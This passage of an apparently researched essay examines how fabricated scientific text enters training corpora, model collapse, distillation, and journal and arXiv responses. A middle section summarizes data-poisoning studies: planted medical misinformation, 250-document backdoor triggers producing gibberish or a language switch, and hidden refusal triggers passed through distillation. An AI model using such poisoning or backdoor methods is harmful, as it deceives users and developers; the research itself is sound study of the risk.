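Text that a model writes entirely by itself may well contain more errors. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes new training documents related to existing ones. These synthetic documents contained more factual errors than the real ones, but nobody had filtered them for accuracy, and their error rate is a poor guide to the error rate of pages that people wrote with a chatbot's help and then checked.

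The low shares on .edu and .gov sites are also weak evidence that scientific papers contain few fabricated references. A paper can be almost entirely human-written and still cite something that doesn't exist. PubMed Central, which accounts for most of the hallucinated references in the August 2025 estimate by Zhao and colleagues, is on a .gov site. arXiv is on .org and many publishers use .com, so those shares don't cover them.

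### Retracted papers and the missing count

Gracia seems to have made the only direct count of known bad papers in a named training corpus. He searched peS2o for the titles of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, and estimated that the corpus contains about 12,200 of them, or roughly 3 in every 10,000 documents. For 79 percent of a sample of 145, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction.

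In Gracia's first check of the title matching, 25 of 30 matches were correct, which fell short of the standard he had set, but a larger check found 145 of 150 correct. The 79 percent figure is less reliable than the count of titles because a single AI model did nearly all the reading.

A retracted paper need not contain a fabricated term, since even a paper with invented measurements can use normal vocabulary. Among the matches, the retraction notices mention errors or unreliable results in 27 percent of cases, a paper mill or manipulated peer review in 22 percent, and faked data in 7 percent. Publishers have not yet retracted most of the papers with tortured phrases, so a count of retractions would miss them.

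Nobody seems to have published a count of tortured phrases, hallucinated references or "vegetative electron microscopy" in any training corpus. This is the most important missing measurement of how fabricated text gets from published papers into models. Tools that could help make such a count already exist. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index that can count exact phrases in 5 trillion tokens of text and retrieve the documents containing them. The index takes 7 bytes per token, so one for FineWeb would need about 105 terabytes. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a more compact index for internet-scale text. A related tool, OLMoTrace, finds long passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data.

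A researcher could search such an index for the more than 8,000 phrases on the Problematic Paper Screener's list, but would still have to separate papers that use a phrase from pages that discuss it. This is easier for "vegetative electron microscopy" in corpora that end in 2024, because the report that made the phrase famous appeared in February 2025.

Dolma 3 would also allow a clean test of whether a model learned about bixonimania from its training data. Its web pages run to the end of December 2024, several months after the hoax went online and more than a year before the press exposed it. Researchers could search the corpus for the word, then check whether Olmo 3 gives details from the hoax with web search switched off.

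Gracia's other counts show that errors can remain in corpora long after someone has corrected them. He searched for 1,764 mistakes that the European Union had officially corrected in its laws, and found at least 124 still uncorrected in the French and Italian parts of FineWeb-2, a multilingual relative of FineWeb. For 113 of these, he confirmed the error on a page outside the EU's websites, so other sites had copied the faulty text. He also found 60 known errors in internet standards in a small sample of FineWeb, although only 2 count under a stricter rule about dates.

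He then asked five models 59 questions whose answers depended on serious errors in EU law. When a model committed to one version, it gave the faulty one 45 percent of the time, close to chance. To test whether training text was responsible, he compared a model trained on legal texts with the general model it was based on. The legal model preferred the faulty wording in 53.0 percent of pairs and the general model in 54.6 percent, so the extra legal text had not increased the preference for errors. Finding an error in a corpus is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned it.

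### A rough estimate in tokens

In the absence of a count, one can estimate how much space fabricated references might take up. Zhao and colleagues put the number of hallucinated references in 2025 at 146,932 across their four collections. At about 40 tokens each,

146,932 × 40 ≈ 5.9 million tokens

In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that is about 4 in 10 million. The estimate assumes that every affected paper enters the corpus once, with its reference list intact. Paywalls and filters would lower the figure. Repeated snapshots and papers outside the four collections could each raise it several times over. Even a tenfold increase would make it only 4 in a million.

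Tortured phrases probably don't take up much more. The Screener's September 2026 table listed about 26,300 flagged papers, and a full paper in peS2o averages about 4,400 words. Counting all the text in the flagged papers, not just the tortured phrases, gives about 115 million words, or 150 million tokens, which is 1 token in 100,000.

Such amounts give developers little reason to worry about a model's general ability, but fabricated text's share of the whole corpus is the wrong measure for judging what the model will output about a particular term.

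### Why a few examples can be enough

Suppose that a certain context occurs n times in a corpus, and that k of those times a false continuation follows it. A model that reproduced these frequencies exactly would give the false continuation a probability of

k/n

This formula doesn't include the total size of the corpus. If only five pages give a cause for bixonimania and all five give blue light, the fraction is 1. If five pages wrongly attribute conjunctivitis to blue light and 100,000 others give real causes, the fraction is about 0.00005. Real models generalize from similar contexts and don't simply count, but competition between true and false descriptions still matters, and a made-up disease has no true descriptions.

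The fraction also depends on the context. In descriptions of machine-learning methods, "random forest" is far more common than "arbitrary timberland", so a model is unlikely to write the tortured phrase unprompted. But a user may ask what "arbitrary timberland" means, and that phrase appears only in the garbled papers and on pages that discuss it as an error.

Rare terms are also harder to learn. Models are unreliable on true facts that appear only once in training, such as most people's birthdays, and there is no obvious reason they would learn false ones better. So a fabrication has the best chance if it appears often enough for the model to learn it and true statements on the same subject are scarce.

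Most hallucinated references probably fail the first condition, because each is a different invention and many may never appear in a second paper. Training on all 146,932 would give a model many examples of plausible references but little chance to memorize any particular one. "Education Governance and Datafication", with its 43 citations, is more likely to be memorized, and the most common tortured phrases are more likely still.

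How often a fabricated term appears in a training corpus depends heavily on duplicate removal. If twenty papers contain a term and each paper is in thirty snapshots, a corpus that removes duplicates only within each snapshot could contain the term 600 times, while one that removes them across all snapshots would contain it 20 times. A count of unique papers would be 20 for both, so researchers who search for fabrications should count every copy the model trained on.

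### How many false documents change a model's answers

Researchers have tested the effect of small amounts of false text by planting it in training data. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, added medical misinformation to The Pile, a public training dataset. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 percent. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that the model's scores on standard language tests didn't change, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

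In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether it takes more planted documents to poison a larger model. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training set. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

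Planting 250 documents worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Planting 100 documents didn't work. Further experiments taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many planted examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the text. Later training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

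| | False or planted tokens | Share of corpus | Documents with the same lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated references, 2025 (estimate) | 5.9 million | 0.00004% | Probably one or a few |
| Alber and colleagues | 1 million | 0.001% | 2,000 |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 420,000 | 0.00016% | 250 |

The hallucinated references contain more tokens than either set of planted documents, but they make up a smaller share of their corpus. Neither comparison helps much in predicting what a model will learn, because the planted documents were all designed to teach a model the same thing, while the references are unrelated to each other. The 22 papers that contain the same nonsense term are therefore more like a planted attack than the 146,932 references are.

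The two experiments fit the argument about competition. There is an enormous amount of accurate text about vaccines, and 2,000 false articles changed the output only modestly. The trigger phrase had no other established use, and 250 documents were enough for near-total success. But the experiments measured very different things, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would plant the same number of false statements about several subjects and vary how much true text each subject has.

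Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could teach models an automatic response, but a model might need more or fewer to learn a falsehood, such as that a disease exists. Their largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of the 5.9 trillion in Dolma 3's final mix. The number of documents needed stayed constant over the range they tested and may do so beyond it, but this is not established for the biggest models.

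Most differences between planted attacks and accidental errors make the attacks more effective. An attacker can repeat one message in every document, choose a trigger that nobody else uses, and write text that will pass the filters. The planted gibberish also took up hundreds of tokens in each document. An accidental term may appear only once in a paper of several thousand words, where little in the surrounding text would lead the model to associate it with anything false.

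Some people now offer bad training data deliberately. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Poison Fountain, which describes its output as poisoned training data. Three members of the research team checked 322 of its documents by hand and found at least one defect in 219, or 68 percent. The defects included false facts, broken logic and calls to software functions that don't exist, all in text and code that looked normal. Defects are far more common in these documents than in the scientific literature. The audit did not measure how much of Poison Fountain's output developers collect or keep.

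Real authors keep repeating accidental errors in ordinary papers, which gives these errors one advantage over the attacks. To measure the effect of this repetition, researchers could insert an invented laboratory method into otherwise genuine papers, once per paper, and train small models on corpora with 5, 20, 100 or 500 such papers. They could then check whether each model defines the method when asked and whether it ever mentions it unprompted.

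## Whether models pass fabrications to one another

A model that has learned a fabricated term can pass it on by writing it into text that later trains another model. This inheritance is different from model collapse, which often comes up in discussions of the risk. Collapse is the loss of quality and variety when successive generations of models are trained on model-written text, and it tends to remove rare terms, whether true or false. Models can also produce the same falsehood independently because their developers use similar data and methods, which is easy to mistake for inheritance.

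### Model collapse

The standard demonstration comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into 64-token blocks, had the model continue each block, and trained the next model on these continuations. They repeated this for nine generations.

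They measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. Later models, trained only on generated text, scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original articles, performance declined only slightly.

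The generated text became more typical on average, but later models also wrote some passages that the original model would never have produced. So collapse can introduce errors as well as remove content, though the paper doesn't trace any particular error from one generation to the next.

A bell curve shows the main mechanism. Suppose that each generation draws n numbers from a normal distribution with variance σ², calculates their average and variance, and uses these to define the next distribution. A sample's average lies in the middle of that sample, so the numbers are closer to it on average than to the true mean. If one calculates the variance by dividing by n, it comes out slightly too small:

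expected variance in the next generation = (1 − 1/n) × σ²

After t generations of n samples each, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗ times the original. With n = 100, it falls by 1 percent per generation, leaving about 37 percent after 100 generations. Values far from the average, which correspond to rare content in text, become less and less likely to appear.

Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead, which removes this shrinkage on average. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a fall of 50 percent followed by a rise of 50 percent leaves 75 percent of the original. Nearly every run therefore shrinks eventually, while a few runs with enormous variance keep the average up.

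### What happens when real data are kept

In that example each generation's data replace the previous generation's. Suppose instead that the new samples go into a pool with all the earlier ones, starting with a batch of real data, and that each generation fits the whole pool. The samples from generation t make up only 1/t of the pool at that point, so a chance error in them shifts the fitted average by 1/t as much and adds 1/t² as much to the expected squared error. The total error is then proportional to

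1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations follow. With replacement the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + … and has no limit. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) finds the same contrast in linear regression, where the error grows steadily if new data replace the old and stays bounded if they accumulate.

The web is closer to a pool that keeps all earlier data, since most old pages stay available, but the share of new text that is real is falling. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that training eventually fails if the share of real data mixed into each generation is gradually reduced. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, probably because the pool it studies keeps all earlier data.

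Real web text also comes from many models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents models as points in a network, with arrows showing which ones learn from which. A model that trains only on its own output collapses, and so does any model that learns from it, even one that also gets reliable data. If every model receives reliable data, either directly or through other models, the errors stay under control. The result concerns statistical models much simpler than a chatbot, but it suggests that a developer's own clean data may not prevent collapse if some of the other training text comes from a model that trains only on its own output.

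Practical evidence suggests milder effects than the theory does. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Some of the training text was synthetic, meaning that a model had written it. This text consisted of either rephrased web pages or new textbook chapters based on keywords or outlines.

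Models trained on one third rephrased pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy at predicting text 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least with large amounts of data. Training on textbook chapters alone gave clearly worse results. A mixture with one third textbooks eventually beat web text, but one with two thirds did not. Kang and colleagues call this mixed evidence on collapse, since only the textbook mixtures showed the predicted pattern.

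The study covers one round of training, so it can't show what happens over repeated rounds. It also scores models on how well they predict held-out text, which is nearly useless for finding fabricated terms. A model that rephrases a page about bixonimania will probably keep the disease in it, and training on the rephrased page could still improve the average score.

Later overviews disagree with these results in tone. Xie and Hu (2026) write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse, and that researchers generally consider it irreversible. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Some researchers use it for any model that does much worse than it would have done on the same amount of real data, and others for a model whose output barely resembles the original. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues say in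 *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* that the experiments remain fragmented and use varying measures, and they are building a common testing framework.

### Why collapse doesn't spread a false term

Shumailov and colleagues also analyze a simpler case, in which each generation copies items at random from the previous one. If 1 in 1,000 descriptions of an electron microscope initially calls it "vegetative", chance makes this share rise or fall a little in each generation, but on average it stays the same. Eventually one name displaces all the others, and the nonsense name has a 0.1 percent chance of being the one that survives.

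Collapse therefore removes rare terms first, whether they are true or false. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the number of generations a word survives is roughly proportional to its frequency in the original corpus, so a term from two dozen papers should disappear long before a common word like "scanning".

Collapse could still increase fabrication indirectly, because a model that has lost a fact may guess. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly retrained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on Wikipedia text that was 25, 50 or 100 percent model-written. They tested each generation on 100 questions in each of five subjects, such as geography and world religions. Accuracy fell while the answers remained well formed and confident. This began within a few generations when all the text was model-written, and much later when only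 25 percent was. The models trained entirely on model-written text later produced gibberish.

One of their examples concerns a political alliance in ancient India. In the run with 50 percent synthetic text, the first retrained model gave the correct answer, "Brahminic orthodoxy", with a probability of 0.95. By generation 11, the model gave a wrong answer, "Legalistic asceticism", with a probability of 0.98. However, the original model had also been wrong, with a third answer. The test supplied all the options, and nothing suggests that the false one had appeared in the synthetic text. The experiment is good evidence that small models can lose facts while staying fluent, but it doesn't show a falsehood passing from one model to the next.

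Narrower training text slowed the loss of accuracy. When Keisha and colleagues used only text related to world religions, accuracy on that subject fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 points when they used general text.

### Inheriting a falsehood from a teacher

Developers often deliberately train one model on another's output. In distillation, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a smaller student model learns to copy a more capable teacher. The student may train on text the teacher wrote, or on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token. A model trained on AI-written web pages gets only the text.

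In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), some teacher models had trained on the questions of a standard test, and others had a hidden trigger that made them refuse requests. Student models picked up the test-related behavior from the teachers' text, and even from number sequences the teachers had written. The trigger passed weakly or not at all through text, but it could pass much more strongly when the students saw the teachers' full probabilities. The paper's explanation is that the sampled text rarely showed the triggered behavior, so the students had little to learn from.

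By the same reasoning, a fabricated term should pass to the next model only if the older model writes it. GPT-3 could complete a garbled page from 1959 with "vegetative electron microscopy", but if it wrote "scanning electron microscopy" whenever a user asked about microscopes, a model trained on its answers would mostly learn the correct name.

The result with number sequences is stranger because the sequences had nothing to do with the test. Xie and Hu describe a related effect called subliminal learning. Researchers gave a model a preference for owls, had it write unrelated data, and trained a copy of the original model on that data. The copy also came to prefer owls. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different original models, so it is probably more relevant to successive models from one company than to text that spreads across the web. A preference is also much less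 specific than a disease name, and I would not expect a model to learn the word "bixonimania" from a list of numbers.

Student models can make errors that don't come from a falsehood in the teacher's text. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines questions that students answered correctly before distillation and wrongly afterwards. In some cases the student had inherited the teacher's overconfidence. It no longer held back when uncertain, and filled gaps in its knowledge with fluent errors. This overconfidence may matter more than any single inherited error, because it leads the student to invent new ones more often.

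No experiment seems to have followed one made-up term through several models. Researchers could train a small teacher model on papers that mention an invented laboratory method, have it write many ordinary texts about laboratory work, and train a student model on those texts alone. They would then count how often the method appears in the teacher's training text, the teacher's output and the student's output. Xie and Hu also ask whether traits survive several rounds of distillation.

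### Inventing the same thing independently

Churilov's data on invented package names is the best evidence that models from different companies invent the same things. All five of his models produced the same 104 nonexistent names. These were fewer than 5 percent of the different names the models invented, but they accounted for 42 percent of the times that any model recommended a nonexistent package (2,699 of 6,363).

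For each pair of models, Churilov also divided the number of invented names that both had produced by the number that at least one had produced. This overlap averaged 0.22. It was highest for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, at 0.34, with 344 of 1,005 names in common. One of the two may have been trained on the other's output, but shared tutorials or naming conventions could also explain the overlap, and Churilov draws no conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the lowest overlaps, at 0.18, even though the same company developed both.

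Other results suggest that models share fewer invented names. In the earlier test that Churilov repeated, which used models from 2024, 81 percent of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one model. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found 47 invented Python modules among the 403 that five newer models used, and concludes that these models mostly make one-off errors instead of all inventing the same package. This doesn't really contradict Churilov, because most of the invented names he found weren't common to all models either. With only 47 inventions, a study could easily miss a small group of names that recur very often.

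Models also agree about made-up concepts. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, asked 13 models from four families to write multiple-choice questions about things that don't exist, in 17 subjects from physics to religion. For each subject, each model wrote 20 direct questions and 20 based on a paragraph it had first written about an invented concept, making 8,840 questions in all. Each question had four options, and the model that wrote it had to mark one as correct. The researchers then shuffled the options and gave the questions to all 13 models, without the paragraphs.

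Among the questions they answered, the models chose the marked option 54 percent of the time for direct questions and 86 percent for those based on a paragraph. Random guessing would give 25 percent. The 86 percent is surprising because the answering model never saw the paragraph containing the information that was supposed to determine the answer.

Zhou and colleagues looked for simple explanations. In the paragraph-based questions, the marked option was often the longest, but choosing the longest every time would not reach 86 percent. They also guessed the answers to 340 questions themselves and did much worse than the models. When four open models scored each option without seeing the others, the most probable option was the marked answer only about a third of the time for direct questions and about half the time for the rest. The models were evidently responding to something in how the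 options compared with one another.

Older models, such as GPT-NeoX 20B, which predates ChatGPT, could not do this, while Mistral 7B could, even in a version without chatbot training. The comparison is only weak evidence that newer models learned from ChatGPT's text on the web, because they are also better in general and their developers use more similar data.

The experiment also makes agreement easier than it would be in ordinary use, because the answering model got the invented concept and only had to pick one of four answers. Asking 13 models to name a new concept in physics would test whether they invent the same name, and they would probably agree far less. When Kalai and his colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, they got three different wrong titles.

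Fabrications that several models share can still make inheritance more likely, because they recur often enough for a later model to learn them. If several popular models keep recommending the same nonexistent package, tutorials by unrelated authors will contain its name, and the name will appear in many sources in a later model's training data. It would then be almost impossible to tell whether the later model had learned the name or invented it again.

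### A simple model of the loop

One can estimate how much these effects would add up to with a small calculation. Let e be the share of statements in a body of training text that are fabricated, and let s be the share of new text that is machine-written. People fabricate statements at rate b. Models invent new fabrications at rate h and also repeat a fraction r of the old ones. If r is 0.8 and 1 percent of the training text is fabricated, for example, then 0.8 percent of a model's statements repeat an old fabrication. The share in the next generation of text is

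e′ = (1 − s)b + s(h + r·e)

The share stops changing when e′ equals e, which gives

e = ((1 − s)b + s·h) / (1 − s·r)

Suppose people fabricate 0.1 percent of their statements (b = 0.001) and models invent 0.5 percent of theirs (h = 0.005). With r = 0.8, the fabricated share settles at 0.25 percent if a quarter of new text is machine-written, and at about 1.6 percent if 90 percent is. These rates are assumptions, so the comparison between cases is more useful than the percentages.

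| Fraction of old fabrications repeated (r) | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.46% |
| 0.5 | 0.23% | 0.40% | 0.84% |
| 0.8 | 0.25% | 0.50% | 1.64% |
| 0.95 | 0.26% | 0.57% | 3.17% |

In the left column, the fabricated share would be only about a third higher if models repeated nearly everything than if they repeated nothing, because most of the machine-written fabrications would be new. In the right column, repetition can multiply the share by seven. Today's web is probably no further along than the left column, since about 24 percent of crawlable pages contain AI text and people wrote parts of many of those pages.

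The model makes several strong assumptions. It treats all statements alike, although real language models are far more likely to repeat a common tortured phrase than a reference that appeared once. For most hallucinated references, r is probably close to zero. The model also assumes that the rates stay constant, nobody corrects anything, and each generation trains only on the text produced since the last one.

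That last assumption affects how quickly e changes but not the value it settles at, as long as s is the machine-written share of all the text being added. If old text stays in the pool, e changes more slowly. Keeping old data does limit model collapse, because collapse comes from random sampling errors, which matter less in a larger pool. Invention adds errors in the same direction every time, so a larger pool only slows their buildup. Developers could hold e down by giving old human text a fixed share of every training corpus, which amounts to lowering s.

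The model also assumes that people never repeat a machine's fabrications, but copied reference lists show that they do. If people repeat a fraction c of existing fabrications, the denominator becomes 1 − s·r − (1 − s)c. With c = 0.5, the share at s = 0.25 rises from 0.25 to 0.47 percent. Copying by people can therefore add more than copying by models while most text is human-written.

Runaway growth requires s·r to reach 1 in the original version. Because s can't exceed 1, r would have to be at least 1, and above 1.1 if 90 percent of text is machine-written. Models would then write old fabrications more often than these appear in their training data. This could happen for a single term. If a made-up disease is the only thing in the corpus that matches a set of symptoms, a model that always outputs its most probable answer will name the disease every time. It seems unlikely for fabrications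 in general, because most of them are rare and compete with correct statements.

Runaway growth could also occur if bad training text makes models invent more. Suppose h rises by g for every unit of e. Then r + g replaces r in the denominator, and at s = 0.9 and r = 0.8, g above about 0.31 would be enough. Collapse could contribute if models lost rare facts and guessed instead. Results from Keisha and colleagues make this plausible for a small model that trains on little else, but they don't provide an estimate of g.

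### Could filtering, verification and search win the race?

One reason to doubt that fabrications will build up is that developers are trying to reduce h and r while s rises. If s doubled from 0.25 to 0.5 in the model while h and r both halved, the fabricated share would fall slightly, from 0.25 to 0.22 percent. If s rose to 0.9, the share would still increase to 0.37 percent with both halved, but it would reach 1.64 percent if h and r stayed the same.

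The rate at which models invent package names gives a rough idea of whether h is falling. The best model in Churilov's 2026 test recommended nonexistent packages in 3.63 percent of cases, about the same as the 3.59 percent for the best model of 2024. But weaker models have improved a lot. Open models averaged 21.7 percent in 2024, while the open model in his test, DeepSeek V3.2, was at 4.80 percent. So the average rate across models in use may well have fallen even though the best rate hasn't.

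Churilov tested models without search, and he notes that retrieval could eliminate these errors. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), invented packages fell from 24.7 to 19.3 percent of recommendations, averaged over eight models, when the models always chose the most probable token. Larger models also invented fewer packages than smaller ones in the same family. For example, the rate was 47.9 percent for a small version of Qwen and 27.6 percent for a larger one.

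Developers can also check synthetic text before they train on it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of check in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. A verifier, which is a person or a better model, accepts or rejects each synthetic example. The researchers trained an image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degraded badly without a verifier, but with one they improved until they looked about as good as those from a generator trained on 60,000 real pictures.

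The improvement came from the verifier's knowledge, which also limits the method. Yi and colleagues prove, for linear regression, that repeated training moves a model toward what the verifier treats as correct. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. A language model that has learned "vegetative electron microscopy" would verify microscopy papers poorly, because it would accept the phrase in every round.

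*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* has the model keep only the output it is confident about, without an outside verifier. The proof covers collapse, but I doubt the method would do much against a learned fabrication, since a model may be as confident about a false term it has seen many times as about a true one.

Package names are probably the easiest terms to verify, because a program can look them up in an official registry. But someone can register an invented name, as happened to about 1 percent of Churilov's, and the name then passes the check. In at least one case the new package contained malware. Diseases and laboratory methods have no registry as complete, and a verifier that rejected every unfamiliar term would also reject the names of new discoveries.

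Search has a similar weakness. It can reduce new inventions by giving a model real documents, but it also gives the model recent fabrications that it never saw in training, as the chatbots' answers about bixonimania showed. It can therefore lower h but raise r. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could ask the same questions with search on and off, and count fabrications that already existed online separately from new ones. A single total could fall even while the share of repeats grew.

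## Correcting papers, indexes and models

Better models and search may reduce new fabrications, but existing ones remain until somebody corrects them. Maxim Topaz, who led the Lancet audit, told Retraction Watch that the "contamination" his team found "does not go away when the AI gets better".

### What journals do about a fabricated reference

An editor who learns of a fabricated reference can add a note that the journal is investigating, publish a correction that explains the change, or retract the paper. A retracted paper normally stays online with a label and a notice giving the reasons, so people who relied on it can see what happened.

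A journal can act quickly if it wants to. The paper that credited Ivan Oransky with an invented *Nature* article appeared on 13 November 2025. By 19 November, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025), the journal had added an editor's note promising action after further investigation. But this paper had an unusually alert audience, because it attacked PubPeer and its fake references named well-known investigators of research fraud.

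When the Lancet team checked in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98 percent of the 2,810 papers with fabricated references. The team didn't publish its results until May, so the figure mainly measures how rarely publishers find such references unprompted. Some of the papers were only weeks old. Checking the same papers again in 2027 would be a fairer test of how publishers respond once they know about the fabricated references.

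Editors also disagree about how to respond. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of JAMA and JAMA Pediatrics, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for the whole text. They hope this would make other authors check their references. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the response should depend on what the reference supports. Topaz similarly would retract a paper if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, but thinks a correction may be enough for one or two incidental ones.

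Bauchner and Rivara's rule would mean retracting all 2,810 papers, whereas retracting only those with three or more fabricated references would reduce the number to about 250. Their rule would also make retractions less informative, since a reader couldn't tell from the label whether the authors had faked their data or failed to check one reference in the introduction.

Publishers' policies differ too. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with suspicious references back to their authors, and usually rejects them if the problem affects more than a small proportion of the references or seriously damages the paper's integrity. PLOS doesn't automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct. Renee Hoch, its head of publication ethics, said that misconduct requires intent, which the author's institution has to judge, not the journal. This needn't delay a correction,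 because a journal can establish that a work doesn't exist without knowing why the author cited it.

Intent is also hard to infer from the reference itself. Researchers told Nature that AI-generated references often combine pieces of real publications, but that human errors can look similar. Decades before chatbots, people merged two of Gerard Salton's papers into one that didn't exist.

### arXiv's one-year ban

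arXiv avoids the question of intent by penalizing authors for not checking. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalties on social media in May 2026. FlowingData (2026) reproduces the main points. Authors are responsible for everything in their paper, however they produced it. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output, arXiv bans them for a year. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed venue has to accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv.

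Hallucinated references and remarks that a chatbot addressed to the author both count as incontrovertible evidence. 404 Media quotes one such remark, in which the chatbot offers a 200-word summary and asks whether to change anything. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had punished violations of its code of conduct before, but until recently had no standard penalty for this kind of violation. He said arXiv was publicizing the penalties as a deterrent and that moderators would consider appeals.

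Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a somewhat milder policy to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and whether arXiv requires peer review first depends on the reason for the suspension. It typically lifts the restriction after three peer-reviewed submissions. All co-authors who agreed to be listed usually share responsibility. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper, arXiv may suspend that member but leaves the main sanction to the collaboration.

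Enforcement is the weak point. arXiv selects papers for scrutiny with a standard program for detecting AI-written text, and Dietterich acknowledged that this process could be biased. The program is a reasonable place to start, because Zhao and colleagues found more hallucinated references in manuscripts that showed signs of AI writing. But an author could write the whole text unaided, use a chatbot only to format the references, and avoid being flagged. Readers can report such papers after arXiv posts them.

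The experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubted that arXiv could enforce the rule at scale, and a rough calculation supports them. Zhao and colleagues estimated that papers posted on arXiv in August 2025 contained 3,353 hallucinated references. If each affected paper had two, nearly 1,700 papers were affected that month. If arXiv caught them all, it would have to suspend several thousand people a month, including some who had made one careless mistake.

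Bans would work better if a few people caused most of the problem. Brian Nosek, director of the Center for Open Science, told Nature that he has "informal evidence" that this is true of AI slop in general. Hallucinated references seem to be different, since most of the increase on arXiv comes from papers with a few bad references among many real ones. Banning the worst offenders would therefore not prevent most of these references, unless the threat also made everyone else more careful.

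Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review company, objected that banned researchers would publish elsewhere. Dietterich answered that this is no reason to let them post on arXiv. He is right about arXiv's own standards, but her objection matters for training data, because crawlers also collect papers from other sites.

No one has yet published a measurement of the rule's effect. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that submissions reached a record 40,363 in September 2026, four months after the announcement. arXiv then tightened its limit on how often each author can submit. The record total shows that the threat of a ban didn't keep people from submitting, but not whether they checked their references. To find out, researchers could extend Zhao and colleagues' monthly estimates past May 2026 and compare arXiv with a server that hadn't changed its penalties.

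### Index records and old copies

Correcting a paper may not remove the fabricated work it cited from citation indexes. A Google Scholar record built from reference lists may survive as long as some of those lists still include the work. Removing the record for "Education Governance and Datafication" could therefore require correcting 43 papers. If Google deleted the record by hand, its software might create it again from the same papers. Little public information exists on how often any index deletes such records.

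Topaz and his co-authors recommend instead that indexes attach integrity warnings that stay with a reference wherever it appears, and that research integrity databases track the fakes. A warning seems more useful than a deletion. Someone who searches for a deleted title finds nothing and may conclude that the index is incomplete, but if they found a flagged record, they would know to stop looking.

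Exposing a bad paper can even make it look better in an index. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report noticed that the Lancet letter cites one of the affected papers. This was the paper's first citation, and citation counts include critical citations as well as approving ones.

Retraction notices also don't reach every copy of a paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, points out that scholars may read an archived version from before the retraction, or a Wikipedia article based on it. Publishers can label the copy on their own site, but not those in university repositories or on authors' home pages.

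Crawled archives also keep old copies of retracted papers. A crawler that revisits the publisher's page after a retraction will collect the labelled version, but earlier snapshots still contain the unlabelled one. FineWeb can include both, while in Dolma 3 the labelled version is more likely to replace the original. Gracia found no mention of the retraction for most of the retracted papers he sampled from peS2o. Old copies may partly explain this, but many of the papers may have been retracted after the developers collected the text.

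### Do models know what journals have retracted?

Thelwall tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline: OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B. He chose 161 retracted articles that had received a lot of attention on social media. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training text ended. He gave each model the title and abstract and asked it whether the article had been retracted, why, and what was in the retraction notice.

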